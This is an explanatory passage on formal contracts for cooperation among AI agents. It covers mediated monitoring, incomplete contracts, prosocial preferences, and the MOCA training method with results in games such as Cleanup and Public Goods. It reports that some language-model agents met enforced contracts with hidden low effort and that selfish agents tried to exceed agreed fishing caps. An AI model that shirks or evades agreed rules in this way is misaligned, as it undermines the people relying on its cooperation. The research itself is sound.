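A gets 0.5 whether it works or shirks, so it is willing to randomise. B expects $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 1.5 - 1.5 = 0.475$ from working and $0.95 \times 1.5 - 0.05 \times 20 = 0.425$ from shirking, so it works. Expected welfare is 0.975. With a larger fine for B, A could shirk less often, and welfare could get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

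However, A is equally willing to shirk all the time, in which case B would still work to avoid the fine and welfare would be 0.5. The contract therefore has both good and bad equilibria, whereas the theorem guarantees that all of them are good.

### Paying someone to watch

A team could have somebody watch the workers instead of relying on their output. But watching is also work, so the watcher may shirk too. Rahman (2009), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, studied this problem with two agents, Robinson and Friday. Friday can work or shirk. Robinson can rest or, at a cost of 1, find out what Friday did, and only Robinson sees the result. If Robinson were paid a flat wage, he would rest, and Friday would then shirk.

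Rahman's solution uses a mediator that gives each agent a private instruction. Suppose that 90% of the time it tells Friday to work, and otherwise it tells him to shirk. When it tells Robinson to monitor, it pays him only if his report matches Friday's instruction: about 1.11 for a correct report of work and 10 for a correct report of shirking. If Robinson monitors, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the cost of monitoring. If he rests and always gives the same report, he also earns 1 on average, so monitoring is no worse for him than guessing. Friday gets a bonus if the mediator told him to work, Robinson monitored, and Robinson's report confirms that Friday worked.

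The mediator can make both monitoring and ordered shirking arbitrarily rare by raising the payments, so the team can get close to the best outcome, in which Friday works and Robinson rests.

Rahman generalises this with a weaker notion of detection than the one for formal contracts. He counts a deviation as detectable if it changes the probabilities of the reports under at least one pattern of behaviour by the others. If every act of disobedience is detectable in this sense, secret contracts can bring a team as close as desired to any outcome. Detection doesn't have to be certain, and no single test has to catch every deviation.

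However, the mediator in the example pays Robinson and Friday with money from outside the team, and Rahman's main result doesn't require payments to sum to zero. This makes it easier to act on evidence that someone deviated when the evidence doesn't show who. A formal contract has to take a fine from one agent and give it to another, so identifying the deviator matters much more. The contracting game also has no mediator. The environment detects whatever the contract depends on, without effort from the agents, and nobody has to report anything.

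### Richer contract spaces

A designer can choose from many contract spaces between a single contract and every possible contract. Haupt and colleagues find that richer spaces raise welfare, even under partial observability. They conclude from this that designing a contract space is a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and that incentives don't pose a separate problem. A richer space contains better contracts, but learners have more trouble finding them.

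A wider choice of contracts can lower total welfare, because the proposer may pick one that is better for itself but worse overall. Suppose A is the proposer and B gets 0 if it rejects a contract. At first, the only contract available gives each agent 5. The designer then adds a contract that gives A 6 and B 1. Without signing payments, A switches to the new contract, and total welfare falls from 10 to 7.

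With signing payments, A can charge B up to 5 for the equal contract and up to 1 for the unequal one.

| | Equal contract (5, 5) | Unequal contract (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's reward without signing payments** | 5 | 6 |
| **A's reward with signing payments** | 10 | 7 |
| **Welfare** | 10 | 7 |

A now prefers the equal contract. As in the proof of the efficiency theorem, a proposer that can charge any amount at signing keeps whatever welfare exceeds the others' rejection values, so it picks the contract with the highest welfare. Adding contracts to the space can raise that maximum but never lower it, as long as the agents play as they did before under each old contract and after a refusal. They might play differently if the game has several equilibria.

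This reasoning also suggests why the result can still hold under partial observability. A signing payment doesn't depend on anything that happens later, so it works just as well when nobody can observe the whole game. Poor observation does limit which contracts are available, and therefore the highest welfare the agents can reach. In the team example with pure strategies, that maximum is 0.5 if contracts can depend only on output and 1 if they can also depend on who worked.

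Hidden information at the time of the vote, however, can prevent a contract that would benefit both agents. In another invented example, a contract would bring A and B a total of 5, and A gets nothing without it. B's rejection value is either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If A leaves B slightly more than 4, B always accepts and A keeps almost 1. If A leaves B slightly more than 0, B accepts half the time and A can expect almost 2.5, so A makes the lower offer. When B's rejection value is 4, B refuses, and the two miss out on a combined gain of 1. Signing payments don't help, because A doesn't know how much it can charge.

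### Contingencies that a contract cannot distinguish

A contract may be unable to depend on some facts about the world, such as how fast a resource regrows, as well as on some actions. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't provide for everything that matters. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents and argues that when contracts are incomplete, self-interested agents will fall short of the optimum under any realistic set of rules.

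One model has a finite set of possible world states, $\omega$, which affect the value of actions. The designer's language groups these states into cells. A mechanism, which can include transfers, fines, restrictions and recommendations, may depend on the cell but not on the state within it. A cell is *incontractible* if no single joint action maximises welfare in all of its states.

Suppose a pond can support a catch of 20 fish in a good month and 10 in a bad one, and a contract can't depend on which kind of month it is. A cap of 10 is lower than necessary in good months, and a cap of 20 allows overfishing in bad ones.

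For a mechanism $M$, Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the average shortfall from the best possible welfare:

$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[W^*(\omega) - \overline{W}^{SI}(M, \omega)\right].$$

Here $W^*(\omega)$ is the highest welfare possible in state $\omega$, and $\overline{W}^{SI}(M, \omega)$ is the welfare of the best equilibrium among self-interested agents. Using the best equilibrium can overstate the welfare the mechanism achieves, since agents might end up in a worse one.

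An incontractible cell does not always produce a gap. The game may have several equilibria, with a different one optimal in each state, and the definition picks the best equilibrium for each state. Huang and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition, strict incontractibility, which requires that under any available mechanism, with positive probability, a state occurs in which no jointly optimal action is an equilibrium. They prove in Theorem 6 that under this condition $\Delta(M)$ is above zero for every mechanism.

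That conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition. If no optimal joint action is an equilibrium in some state, the best equilibrium in that state is worse than the optimum, which lowers the average across states too. The theorem's practical relevance therefore depends on how strong the case is that real settings meet the condition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails if contracts can distinguish everything relevant, or if unlimited transfers can depend on the right outcome. They reasonably consider complete contracts unrealistic, but an incomplete contract may still be good enough.

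A corollary is that the gap is at least some fixed $\eta > 0$ under every mechanism. The model has finitely many states and joint actions and excludes equilibria in which agents randomise, so the gap can take only finitely many values, the smallest of which is positive. This argument fails if agents can randomise. In the team example, no contract based on output achieves a welfare of 1, but larger fines can bring welfare arbitrarily close to 1.

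The result does not contradict the theorem on formal contracts, because it drops the theorem's assumption that a contract can depend on the full state and on everybody's actions. The result also requires that contracts cannot depend on the agents' rewards. If the fishers pooled their rewards and divided them equally, each would have a reason to adjust its catch to the month, even though the contract does not refer to the month. The model excludes such an agreement because its transfers would differ between states in the same cell.

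### Agents that care about the group

Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents as well as the rules. A prosocial agent in their model maximises

$$u_i + \lambda W,$$

where $u_i$ is its own reward, $W$ is welfare, and $\lambda$ measures how much it cares about the group. A selfish agent has a $\lambda$ of 0.

This helps because a prosocial agent can respond to anything it knows, even if a contract can't depend on it. In the team example with equally divided output, suppose B works. A then values working at $0.5 + \lambda$ and shirking at $1 + 0.5\lambda$, so it prefers to work if $\lambda$ is above 1. The threshold is the same if B shirks, so both agents work when $\lambda$ is above 1, although nobody can observe their effort.

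The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also 1. An agent with a $\lambda$ of 1 gives its own reward twice the weight of the other agent's, so it has the same incentives as an agent that keeps two thirds of its reward and receives a third of the other's, which is the agreement that resolved the game earlier. In practice, sharing rewards requires somebody who can observe and move them, while making agents prosocial requires somebody who can give them those preferences and convince others that they have them.

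As $\lambda$ grows, the equilibria approach those of a game in which every agent is rewarded only with welfare. Jointly optimal play is always an equilibrium of that game, but this is only an existence result, which is weaker than the theorem on formal contracts. In the earlier game where both agents should choose X, agents who care only about welfare can still get stuck at Y, because one agent switching alone would reduce welfare from 2 to −20.

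Selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and Huang and colleagues note that a single defector can cause cooperation to collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before working together.

### Tests with hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues had five language models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B) play the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In the version with hidden effort, each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to make a high or low effort. Contracts could depend only on whether each player cooperated.

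The models played without a contract, with an unenforced agreement in plain language, or with an enforced one that a coding model had turned into a program. Some players received a prompt to maximise their own payoff, others received one to maximise the group's, and the rest received neither goal. The table shows efficiency averaged over the five models, where 100 is the best score.

| Game | Contract | Selfish | No set goal | Prosocial |
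|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| | Unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| | Enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt | None | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| | Unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| | Enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Enforced contracts changed the behaviour they could cover. Players cooperated 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in Stag Hunt, but often with low effort. Under these contracts, selfish players fell short of the best possible welfare by about 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in Stag Hunt. In the ordinary versions, without hidden effort, the shortfall was 16 points in both games and not statistically significant. This difference is the paper's best evidence that hidden effort, and not just bad contracts, caused the loss.

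The near-perfect prosocial scores are less informative than the middle column, since those models were doing what the prompt asked. Huang and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from games without contracts and find it at or close to zero for every model except GPT-4o, for which it is at least 4.1. They conclude that most models would not close the gap without a prompt to be prosocial. But a purely selfish player would ignore an unenforced agreement, and the models with no set goal did not. With such an agreement, efficiency in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0 to 93.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 0 to 100 for Gemma. They seem to have been willing to keep a promise even though they showed little concern for the group without one.

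### Tests in a fishery

The same researchers also ran 900 games in which the models fished from a shared pond for several months. The fish regrew at a fixed rate in half the games and at a random rate in the rest. Agents could in principle write a perfect rule for how much to catch when the rate was fixed, but the contract could not depend on the rate when it was random.

Moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the total catch by an average of 119.6 and kept the pond alive about four months longer. Contracts had smaller effects, shown here as the change in total catch compared with no contract, with 95% margins.

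| Contract | Fixed regrowth | Random regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced | +31.8 ± 20.9 | +30.3 ± 27.8 |
| Enforced | −27.7 ± 21.5 | −4.6 ± 24.8 |

Measured by total catch, unenforced agreements helped about equally whether regrowth was random or fixed, and enforced contracts did the most harm when regrowth was fixed, where a perfect rule was possible. These results don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that contracts work less well when regrowth is random.

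The models had written bad contracts. They set caps well below what the pond could sustain, so among the least prosocial agents, efficiency with fixed regrowth was 0.65 under enforced contracts and 0.84 without a contract, although the pond lasted about two months longer under contracts. When a contract was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. The contract language could express a better contract, so incompleteness can't explain these losses.

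Enforcement kept the catch within the agreed cap, but selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28.2% of rounds, compared with 38.7% without enforcement.

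## How agents learn to propose and accept contracts

The language models in the fishery could have written better contracts than they did. Reinforcement learners can also fail to find good contracts, because they start with no knowledge of the game and learn only from experience.

In equilibrium, agents have nothing left to learn because each already responds as well as it can to every contract. The efficiency theorem describes the outcomes at which such agents could settle. It does not establish whether learners reach equilibrium, because an agent that has never played under a contract has had no chance to learn how to respond to it or what it is worth.

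### Vanilla contracting

The contract-augmented game is a Markov game, so the simplest approach is to run a standard algorithm on it and let the agents learn to propose, vote and play at once. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* calls this vanilla contracting and uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience with the agents' current policies and makes the actions that turned out better than expected somewhat more likely.

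An invented episode of Cleanup shows how learning can go wrong. Four untrained agents, A to D, have signed a contract that pays 0.15 per piece of waste removed, but they move almost at random. B removes 30 pieces, the others remove none, and the river is still too dirty for apples to grow. A, C and D have each paid 1.50 and received nothing. They would have lost only 0.30 each at a payment of 0.03 per piece, and nothing without a contract. A, the proposer, therefore learns to offer less, and C and D learn to refuse. If all four had removed the same amount by chance, the payments would have cancelled out, and no agent would have learned to favour the contract.

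As A proposes this payment less often, B gets less practice at cleaning for pay. PPO learns from fresh experience, so once A has stopped proposing a contract, the agents try it again only if A picks it at random. They may never learn that the same contract would have made them all better off once B had learned to clean properly.

The paper suggests a similar explanation for the poor results of vanilla contracting in the harder games. Unreliable early estimates of a contract's value may lead the proposer to favour some contracts over others before any agent has learned to respond to them.

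Agents also get far less practice at negotiating than at moving around, because a 1,000-step episode contains only one proposal and one vote. The paper's accompanying code, the Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, comes with a recommendation to train for 10 million steps, which allows for 10,000 proposals. In one of its example configurations, the agents collect 64,000 steps before each update, so each update draws on 64 proposals.

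When the river starts out dirty, discounting makes the proposals even harder to judge, because the agents give up reward early in the episode to get the river cleaned but eat most of the apples later.

### Random contracts first

The remedy in the paper is Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which separates learning to play from learning to negotiate. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a contract at random from the contract space and puts it in force, without a proposal or a vote.
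2. The agents play the episode knowing which contract is in force, and each learns from its own reward, including the transfers.
3. After nine tenths of the episodes, the algorithm freezes the agents' play under every contract, and also their play without one.
4. In each remaining episode, the proposer picks a contract, and every agent's policy gives a probability of accepting it. The algorithm multiplies these probabilities and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the product, the contract takes effect. Otherwise the agents play without a contract.
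5. The frozen policies play out the episode. The resulting rewards train only the proposer's choice of contract and the agents' votes.

The first phase breaks the vicious circle in vanilla contracting because an agent can't avoid a contract that has gone badly so far. B keeps getting episodes in which cleaning earns 0.15 per piece, however much A and the others lost in earlier ones. By the end of the phase, each agent has an estimate of what it would earn under any contract in the space, and early bad luck hasn't made it try the good contracts less often.

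Play is frozen in the second phase, so the value of each contract no longer changes. A voter therefore faces something close to a one-off choice between two fixed gambles, playing with the contract or playing without it. In vanilla contracting, a voter has to judge offers whose value shifts as the other agents learn.

Using the product of the agents' acceptance probabilities doesn't change how often contracts pass. If two agents vote independently and accept with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both accept 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

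The paper describes the split between the two phases as arbitrary. A remark in its appendix gives the first phase a tenth of the steps, but this seems to swap the two phases. The code's documentation confirms that the default negotiation stage follows the paper's method. It also states that the agents learn separately by default, each with its own policy, though the user can make them share one.

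### Contracts as objectives

The "multi-objective" in the name refers to a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent pursues several goals and somebody decides how to weigh them. A delivery robot, for example, might balance speed against battery use. If the weights may change later, a designer can train one policy that takes the weights as an input, drawing new weights at random in every episode. The user can then choose any weights without retraining the robot.

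MOCA treats contracts in the same way, and in Cleanup the match is exact. When a contract pays $p$ for each piece of waste removed, an agent has two objectives: eating apples and removing more waste than the others do on average. The payment $p$ is the weight on the second objective, so drawing a random payment is the same as drawing a random weight.

The comparison is limited because the robot's streets stay the same when its weights change. In Cleanup, changing the payment changes every agent's rewards at once, so the orchard may be crowded at one payment and nearly empty at another. Each agent has to learn how the others respond to the payment as well as how to respond itself. The agents are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium under every contract, and any equilibrium they do reach may not be a good one.

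### Counting only two votes

Even with play frozen, requiring a unanimous vote makes it hard for agents to start learning. Suppose there are eight agents and each of the seven non-proposers initially accepts half of all offers. Leaving aside the proposer's own vote, an offer passes with probability $0.5^7$, or 1 in 128. If the second phase has 1,000 episodes, as it does with 10 million steps, the agents would sign about eight contracts, so the proposer would learn very little about which contracts are good.

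The researchers therefore add a parameter, $\nu$. For each offer, the algorithm samples $\nu$ of the non-proposers and multiplies only their acceptance probabilities. They set $\nu$ to 2 and report that this worked well in all their games. The printed algorithm omits the sampling and multiplies the probabilities of all $n$ agents, so implementing it as printed gives the harder version.

With $\nu = 2$, the offer in the example passes 1 time in 4, or about 250 times in 1,000 episodes. Voters also learn faster because their decisions matter more often. Under the full vote, an agent's decision matters only if the other six all accept, which happens 1 time in 64. With sampling, the agent has a 2 in 7 chance of being one of the two voters, and the other voter accepts half the time, so its decision matters 1 time in 7. Sampling also makes agents less likely to settle into the equilibrium in which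 everyone refuses, but two sampled voters can still block each other.

Because of this sampling, the agents no longer train under the unanimity rule that the theorem relies on. If one of the seven agents is certain to refuse a contract and the other six are certain to accept it, the contract still passes whenever the sample misses the objector, which happens 15 times out of 21 (71%).

Counting only two of the seven votes, drawn at random, during training can teach the proposer to make offers that would fail if all seven counted. In an invented example, the proposer gets 2 without a contract. One contract would give it 40 but leave another agent worse off, so that agent always refuses. A second contract would give the proposer 25 and is acceptable to every agent. In training, the refusing agent's vote is left out with probability $5/7 \approx 0.71$, so the first contract has an expected payoff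 of $0.71 \times 40 + 0.29 \times 2 \approx 29$ for the proposer. This is more than the 25 from the second, so the proposer learns to offer the first. If all seven votes count after training, this offer always fails and the proposer gets 2. If only two count, the contract sometimes binds an agent that would have refused it, as under majority voting.

Sampling voters makes no difference with two or three agents, because every non-proposer votes anyway. The paper's experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, so sampling matters only with four or eight.

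### An example with three payments

To illustrate both phases together, suppose the contract space for A, B, C and D contains payments of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.15 per piece of waste, plus the option of no contract. The numbers are invented and calculated without discounting.

In the first phase, the agents play thousands of episodes at each payment and settle into these habits:

- Without a contract, the river stays dirty most of the time, and each agent eats 2 apples.
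- At 0.03, B removes 100 pieces and then gives up. It eats 2 apples and the others eat 5 each.
- At 0.09, B stays at the river and removes 300 pieces, while the others eat 30 apples each.
- At 0.15, C joins B, and they remove 200 pieces each. A and D eat 40 apples each, and B and C eat 8 each.

After transfers, the agents' values are:

| Payment | A | B | C | D | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
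| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.09 | 21 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 90 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 96 |

At 0.09, for example, B earns $300 \times 0.09 = 27$, and each of the others gives up 9 of its 30 apples' worth of reward.

In the second phase, every agent does better under any of the three contracts than without one, so all the agents learn to accept. Suppose that at some point the voters accept the two higher payments 90% of the time and the lowest, which gains them less, 60% of the time. With two voters per offer, A expects $0.81 \times 21 + 0.19 \times 2 \approx 17.4$ from proposing 0.09, about 16.6 from proposing 0.15, and about 2.7 from proposing 0.03, so it moves towards proposing 0.09.

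In the early episode of vanilla contracting, A would have ranked the payments very differently. When B removed 30 pieces and no apples grew, A's reward was 0 without a contract, −0.30 with a payment of 0.03, −0.90 with 0.09 and −1.50 with 0.15. The best contracts gave A the lowest rewards because they required the highest payments for cleaning that had not yet produced any apples.

A's choice of 0.09 is good but not efficient, because welfare would be 6 higher at 0.15. The contracts in the Cleanup experiments have no signing payment through which A could collect that gain. A also prefers 0.09 only slightly. It learns from the rewards of individual episodes rather than from a table like this one, so with only a few hundred signed contracts, it might settle on 0.15 by luck.

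The code includes a second way to choose a contract, a "negotiation solver" that is off by default. It uses the value functions that the agents learned in the first phase to search for the contract with the highest welfare among those that all agents would accept. In the example it would choose 0.15. The Algorithmic Alignment Lab describes the solver as an addition to the method in the paper. It avoids the difficulty of learning to propose, but replaces the selfish proposer with a planner that has access to everyone's values. A good result with the solver would therefore show that the agents can play well under a good contract and would gain from it, but not that a selfish agent learns to offer it.

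### The cost of learning every contract

The agents have to learn to play under any contract in the space, although they sign only one per episode and may always sign the same one. With 10 million steps, the first phase has 9,000 episodes. If the algorithm draws payments evenly between 0 and 0.2, the range in the Cleanup experiments, each interval of 0.01 gets about 450 episodes. If a contract had three such numbers, there would be 8,000 combinations of intervals, with only about one episode for each.

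A neural network can apply what it learns at one payment to similar ones, so it doesn't need to see every contract. This works less well when the best behaviour changes abruptly. In the Public Goods game from the paper's experiments, each of $n$ agents invests between 0 and 1, and the group shares 1.2 times the total equally. The contract makes each agent pay $\theta$ for every unit it doesn't invest. An extra unit of investment costs an agent 1, returns $1.2/n$ to it, and saves it $\theta$, so investing pays only if

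$$\theta > 1 - \frac{1.2}{n}.$$

An agent should invest everything above this threshold and nothing below it. The threshold is 0.4 with two agents and 0.85 with eight. Contracts range from 0 to 1.2, so if MOCA draws them evenly, two thirds make investing worthwhile with two agents, but only 29% do with eight. Training on the other contracts in the first phase teaches the agents not to invest.

This may help to explain why vanilla contracting did better than MOCA in this game, especially in larger groups. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* attributes the result to the simplicity of the best behaviour, which is just to invest everything. Under a good contract, some agents are likely to find this behaviour by chance early on, so it helps to concentrate on that contract at once. In Cleanup, agents are unlikely to discover the right behaviour so quickly, and an early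 preference for one contract is more likely to be a mistake.

MOCA also needs a contract space, which the designer has to supply. The code requires the user to name one for each contracting run, and the available ones are written for particular games. In Harvest, the contract fines agents for eating apples where few others grow nearby. Its designer had already worked out what causes the orchard to collapse, and left the agents to settle the size of the fine. The paper acknowledges the hand-made contract spaces and the amount of training as limitations.

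Although Haupt and colleagues still present MOCA in the journal version as the answer to exploration problems, it explores only within the contract space it is given. If keeping the river clean required a payment of 0.3 per piece of waste, agents limited to 0.2 would never find that payment.

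## Results in Cleanup, Harvest and the other test games

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* tests contracts in five games. In each game, the proposer picks a single number from a fixed range. The researchers set the upper limit on payments and made other choices for the agents, so the results depend both on how well the agents learn and on whether the range contains a good contract.

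### Five games and five methods

Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge are played over many steps. In Emergency Merge, cars and an ambulance approach a point where they have to merge. Waiting is far worse for the ambulance than for a car, but a selfish driver has no reason to let it through. In the other two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, each player moves once, at the same time as the others.

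| Game | What the contract does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes | 0 to 0.2 |
| Harvest | Fines an agent for eating an apple in a sparse patch | 0 to 10 |
| Emergency Merge | Pays cars for each unit of distance they are behind the ambulance when it goes through | 0 to 100 |
| Public Goods | Fines an agent for each unit it doesn't invest | 0 to 1.2 |
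| Prisoner's Dilemma ($n$ agents) | Fines an agent for defecting | 0 to $n$ |

As the paper describes them, none of these contracts includes a signing payment. The researchers compared five ways of training groups of two, four and eight agents:

- Joint training: a single controller chooses every agent's actions and learns from the total reward.
- Separate training: each agent learns from its own reward, without contracts.
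- Gifting: each agent learns from its own reward and can give some of it away.
- Vanilla contracting: the agents learn to propose, vote and play all at once.
- MOCA: the agents learn to play under random contracts first, and to propose and accept them afterwards.

All five methods used PPO, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. Five runs are few, but they can still show a clear difference, because if two methods were equally good, all five runs of the first would beat all five of the second only once in 252 times. When the runs overlap, it's much harder to rule out luck. MOCA is also compared with four other methods in five games at three group sizes, which makes 60 comparisons, so the worse method could easily score higher in a few by chance.

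The paper gives the training length for the three longer games as 10 million steps in the text but 5 million in one figure caption. The Algorithmic Alignment Lab's documentation for the code recommends 10 million, so that is probably right. The difference matters most for negotiation, which gets only the last tenth of MOCA's training. At 64,000 steps per update, 10 million steps allow about 156 updates. Only about 16 of those train the proposals and votes, or about 8 if the caption is right.

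The paper presents its results as charts of total reward, so this section mostly reports which method earned the most. In general, agents with contracts earned more than agents trained separately or with gifting. Christoffersen likewise reports higher welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the pollution game. The exceptions suggest where the method has trouble.

### One cooperator among defectors

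In the Prisoner's Dilemma for $n$ agents, each agent gets $n$ if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If some cooperate and others defect, each defector gets $n+1$ and each cooperator gets 0. With two agents, these rewards are 3 higher than those in the earlier examples, so the incentives are the same.

Under the contract, each defector pays a fine $f$, which the other agents share equally. With two agents, any fine above 1 leaves mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium, but this is not true with three or more. The following table gives the rewards for four agents and a fine of 2, including the agents' shares of each other's fines.

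| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | – | 16 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.33 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium, since an agent that defects alone gets 3 instead of 4. Having exactly one cooperator is also an equilibrium. If the cooperator also defected, it would get 1 instead of 2. If one of the defectors cooperated, it would get 1.33 instead of 4.33, because two defectors would remain and cooperators get nothing from the game unless everybody cooperates.

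The same reasoning works for any $n$ of at least 3 and any fine $f$ between 1 and $n$. The lone cooperator gets $f$ in fines and would get 1 by defecting. A defector that switched to cooperating would give up $n+1$ to avoid a fine of at most $n$. Two agents are too few for this equilibrium because if the only defector switches, everyone is cooperating.

In the bad equilibrium, $n-1$ agents get $n+1$ each from the game and one gets nothing, which adds up to

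$$(n-1)(n+1) = n^2 - 1.$$

Full cooperation brings a total reward of $n^2$, and the total under the contract is 1 less, whatever the size of the group. With eight agents, the total is 64 under full cooperation, 63 with the contract, and 8 without it, when all eight defect. A chart of total reward could show contracts working almost perfectly while seven of the eight agents were defecting.

The proposer may even prefer this outcome. After fines, a defector gets $n + 1 - f/(n-1)$, which is more than $n$ if the fine is below $n-1$ (4.33 compared with 4 in the table). If the proposer expects to be one of the defectors, it does best by proposing a fine of 1. The agent left cooperating then gets 1, which equals its rejection value. No agent has a reason to refuse, so the contract-augmented game has an inefficient equilibrium even if the agents vote one after another.

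Learners also start out closer to this equilibrium than to full cooperation. If each agent in a group of four cooperates half the time at the start of training, the other three all cooperate only one time in eight, so an agent rarely gets the reward for full cooperation. Cooperating then earns a higher average reward only if the fine is above 4. In a group of eight, the fine would have to be above 8.875. The contracts cap the fine at 4 for groups of four and 8 for groups of eight, so no available fine gives the agents a reason to cooperate at first, and any fine below the maximum pushes them towards defecting. Once cooperators are rare, one agent has a reason to keep cooperating, because it avoids the fine and collects everyone else's.

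A slightly wider range of fines would solve the problem. If the fine is above $n+1$, an agent does better by cooperating whatever the others do, and full cooperation is the only equilibrium. With eight agents, a maximum fine of 10 would have been enough.

### Investing in a public good

The range of allowed fines is wide enough to make investing worthwhile in Public Goods, where the group shares 1.2 times what its members invest. The fine $\theta$ needed is $1 - 1.2/n$, which is 0.4 for two agents, 0.7 for four and 0.85 for eight, all well below the maximum of 1.2.

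One fine in the range is particularly good. If all fines go to the other agents in equal shares, an agent's reward depends on its own investment $a_i$ and on those of the others:

$$\left(\theta - 1 + \frac{1.2}{n}\right)a_i + \left(\frac{1.2}{n} - \frac{\theta}{n-1}\right)\sum_{j \ne i} a_j.$$

When $\theta$ is $1.2(n-1)/n$, which is 0.6, 0.9 or 1.05 for the three group sizes, the second term disappears and the first becomes $0.2a_i$. Each agent then earns exactly what its own investment adds to the group's total, regardless of what the others do, which makes the game very easy to learn.

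The lack of a signing payment does no harm here either, because when everyone invests everything, nobody pays a fine and each agent gets 0.2 under any of the effective contracts. The proposer gains as much as everyone else, so it has no reason to choose a contract that is worse for the group.

Yet this is the game in which MOCA trailed vanilla contracting, perhaps because so many of its random contracts make investing a mistake. If they are spread evenly over the range, the average fine is 0.6. An agent that hasn't yet learned to tell contracts apart responds to this average, and gains or loses the following amounts by investing one more unit:

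| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine needed to make investing pay** | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| **Share of contracts above it** | 67% | 42% | 29% |
| **Average gain from investing a unit** | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

In a pair, an agent that ignores the contract learns to invest, which is right most of the time, but in a group of eight it learns to invest nothing and has to unlearn this for the high fines. Vanilla contracting avoids the problem if the proposer soon settles on a high fine, because the agents then train only under that fine. This explanation fits the result that MOCA fell further behind as the groups grew, but the paper doesn't test it. A test could draw contracts only from the effective part of the range and check whether MOCA catches up.

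### Paying for a clean river

The ranking is reversed in Cleanup, where vanilla contracting had trouble in the larger groups and MOCA did better. Both methods use the same game, range of payments and learning algorithm, so any good payment available to one was also available to the other. Vanilla contracting therefore most likely fell short because its agents failed to learn to use such a payment.

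Because MOCA samples only two voters per offer, some of the contracts in its results for groups of four and eight may have bound agents that would have rejected them. Total reward is not enough to tell whether this happened. One would have to compare each agent's reward with its rejection value, or require every agent's approval after training and count how many contracts still pass.

A payment of at most 0.2 per piece of waste is also a rather weak incentive for an agent to stay at the river. In the 2018 version of Cleanup, a new piece of waste appears every other step on average. Once the initial waste is gone, the cleaners can't remove waste faster than it appears, so together they can earn at most 0.1 per step on average, equal to the reward for one apple every ten steps.

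If one agent does all the cleaning, how does this compare with picking apples? Suppose the orchard produces $Y$ apples per step while the river is clean, and a cleaner that leaves would get an equal share, $Y/n$, for as long as the apples last. It has no short-term reason to leave if

$$0.1 \ge \frac{Y}{n}.$$

With two agents, cleaning becomes less rewarding than eating apples once the orchard produces more than 0.2 apples per step. With eight agents, the limit is 0.8, because a newcomer gets fewer apples in a crowded orchard. Above the limit, the cleaner has a reason to leave and eat until the river is dirty enough to make cleaning worthwhile again. A patient agent might keep cleaning anyway, since leaving would also lose it future apples, but then the payment is only part of its reason to stay.

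The researchers simplified the game, so the actual rates may differ. But the calculation gives a reason to check what the best payment in the range achieves before attributing a disappointing result to the learners. If agents always propose the maximum, the range is probably too narrow.

The agents' observations were simplified as well. The code includes two versions each of Cleanup and Harvest, one where agents see an image and one where they receive hand-designed features. Features save an agent much of the work of finding out what matters. For example, an agent told where the nearest waste is can learn to clean for pay much faster than one that has to recognise waste in an image. The experiments therefore test whether contracts give learners good incentives more than whether learners can handle contracts and a difficult environment together.

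### Harvest with two agents

In Harvest with two agents, separate training did better than contracting. Agents that refused every contract could have played as if trained separately, so a failure of negotiation alone doesn't explain this result. A simple model suggests that small groups have less to gain from a contract in this game, and that many of the available fines are too high.

Suppose an agent can eat an apple in a sparse patch. The apple is worth 1 to it, but slower regrowth will cost the group $x$ apples, which the agents would have shared equally. The group loses overall if $x$ is above 1. The agent bears only $x/n$ of the loss, so it wants to eat the apple unless $x$ is above $n$. Its interests conflict with the group's when

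$$1 < x < n.$$

A selfish agent makes the wrong choice when eating an apple reduces the group's later harvest by between 1 and 2 apples if there are two agents, or between 1 and 8 if there are eight. Selfish agents therefore make the right choice much more often in a pair than in a group of eight, which is consistent with the result from Perolat and colleagues that a single agent learned restraint by itself.

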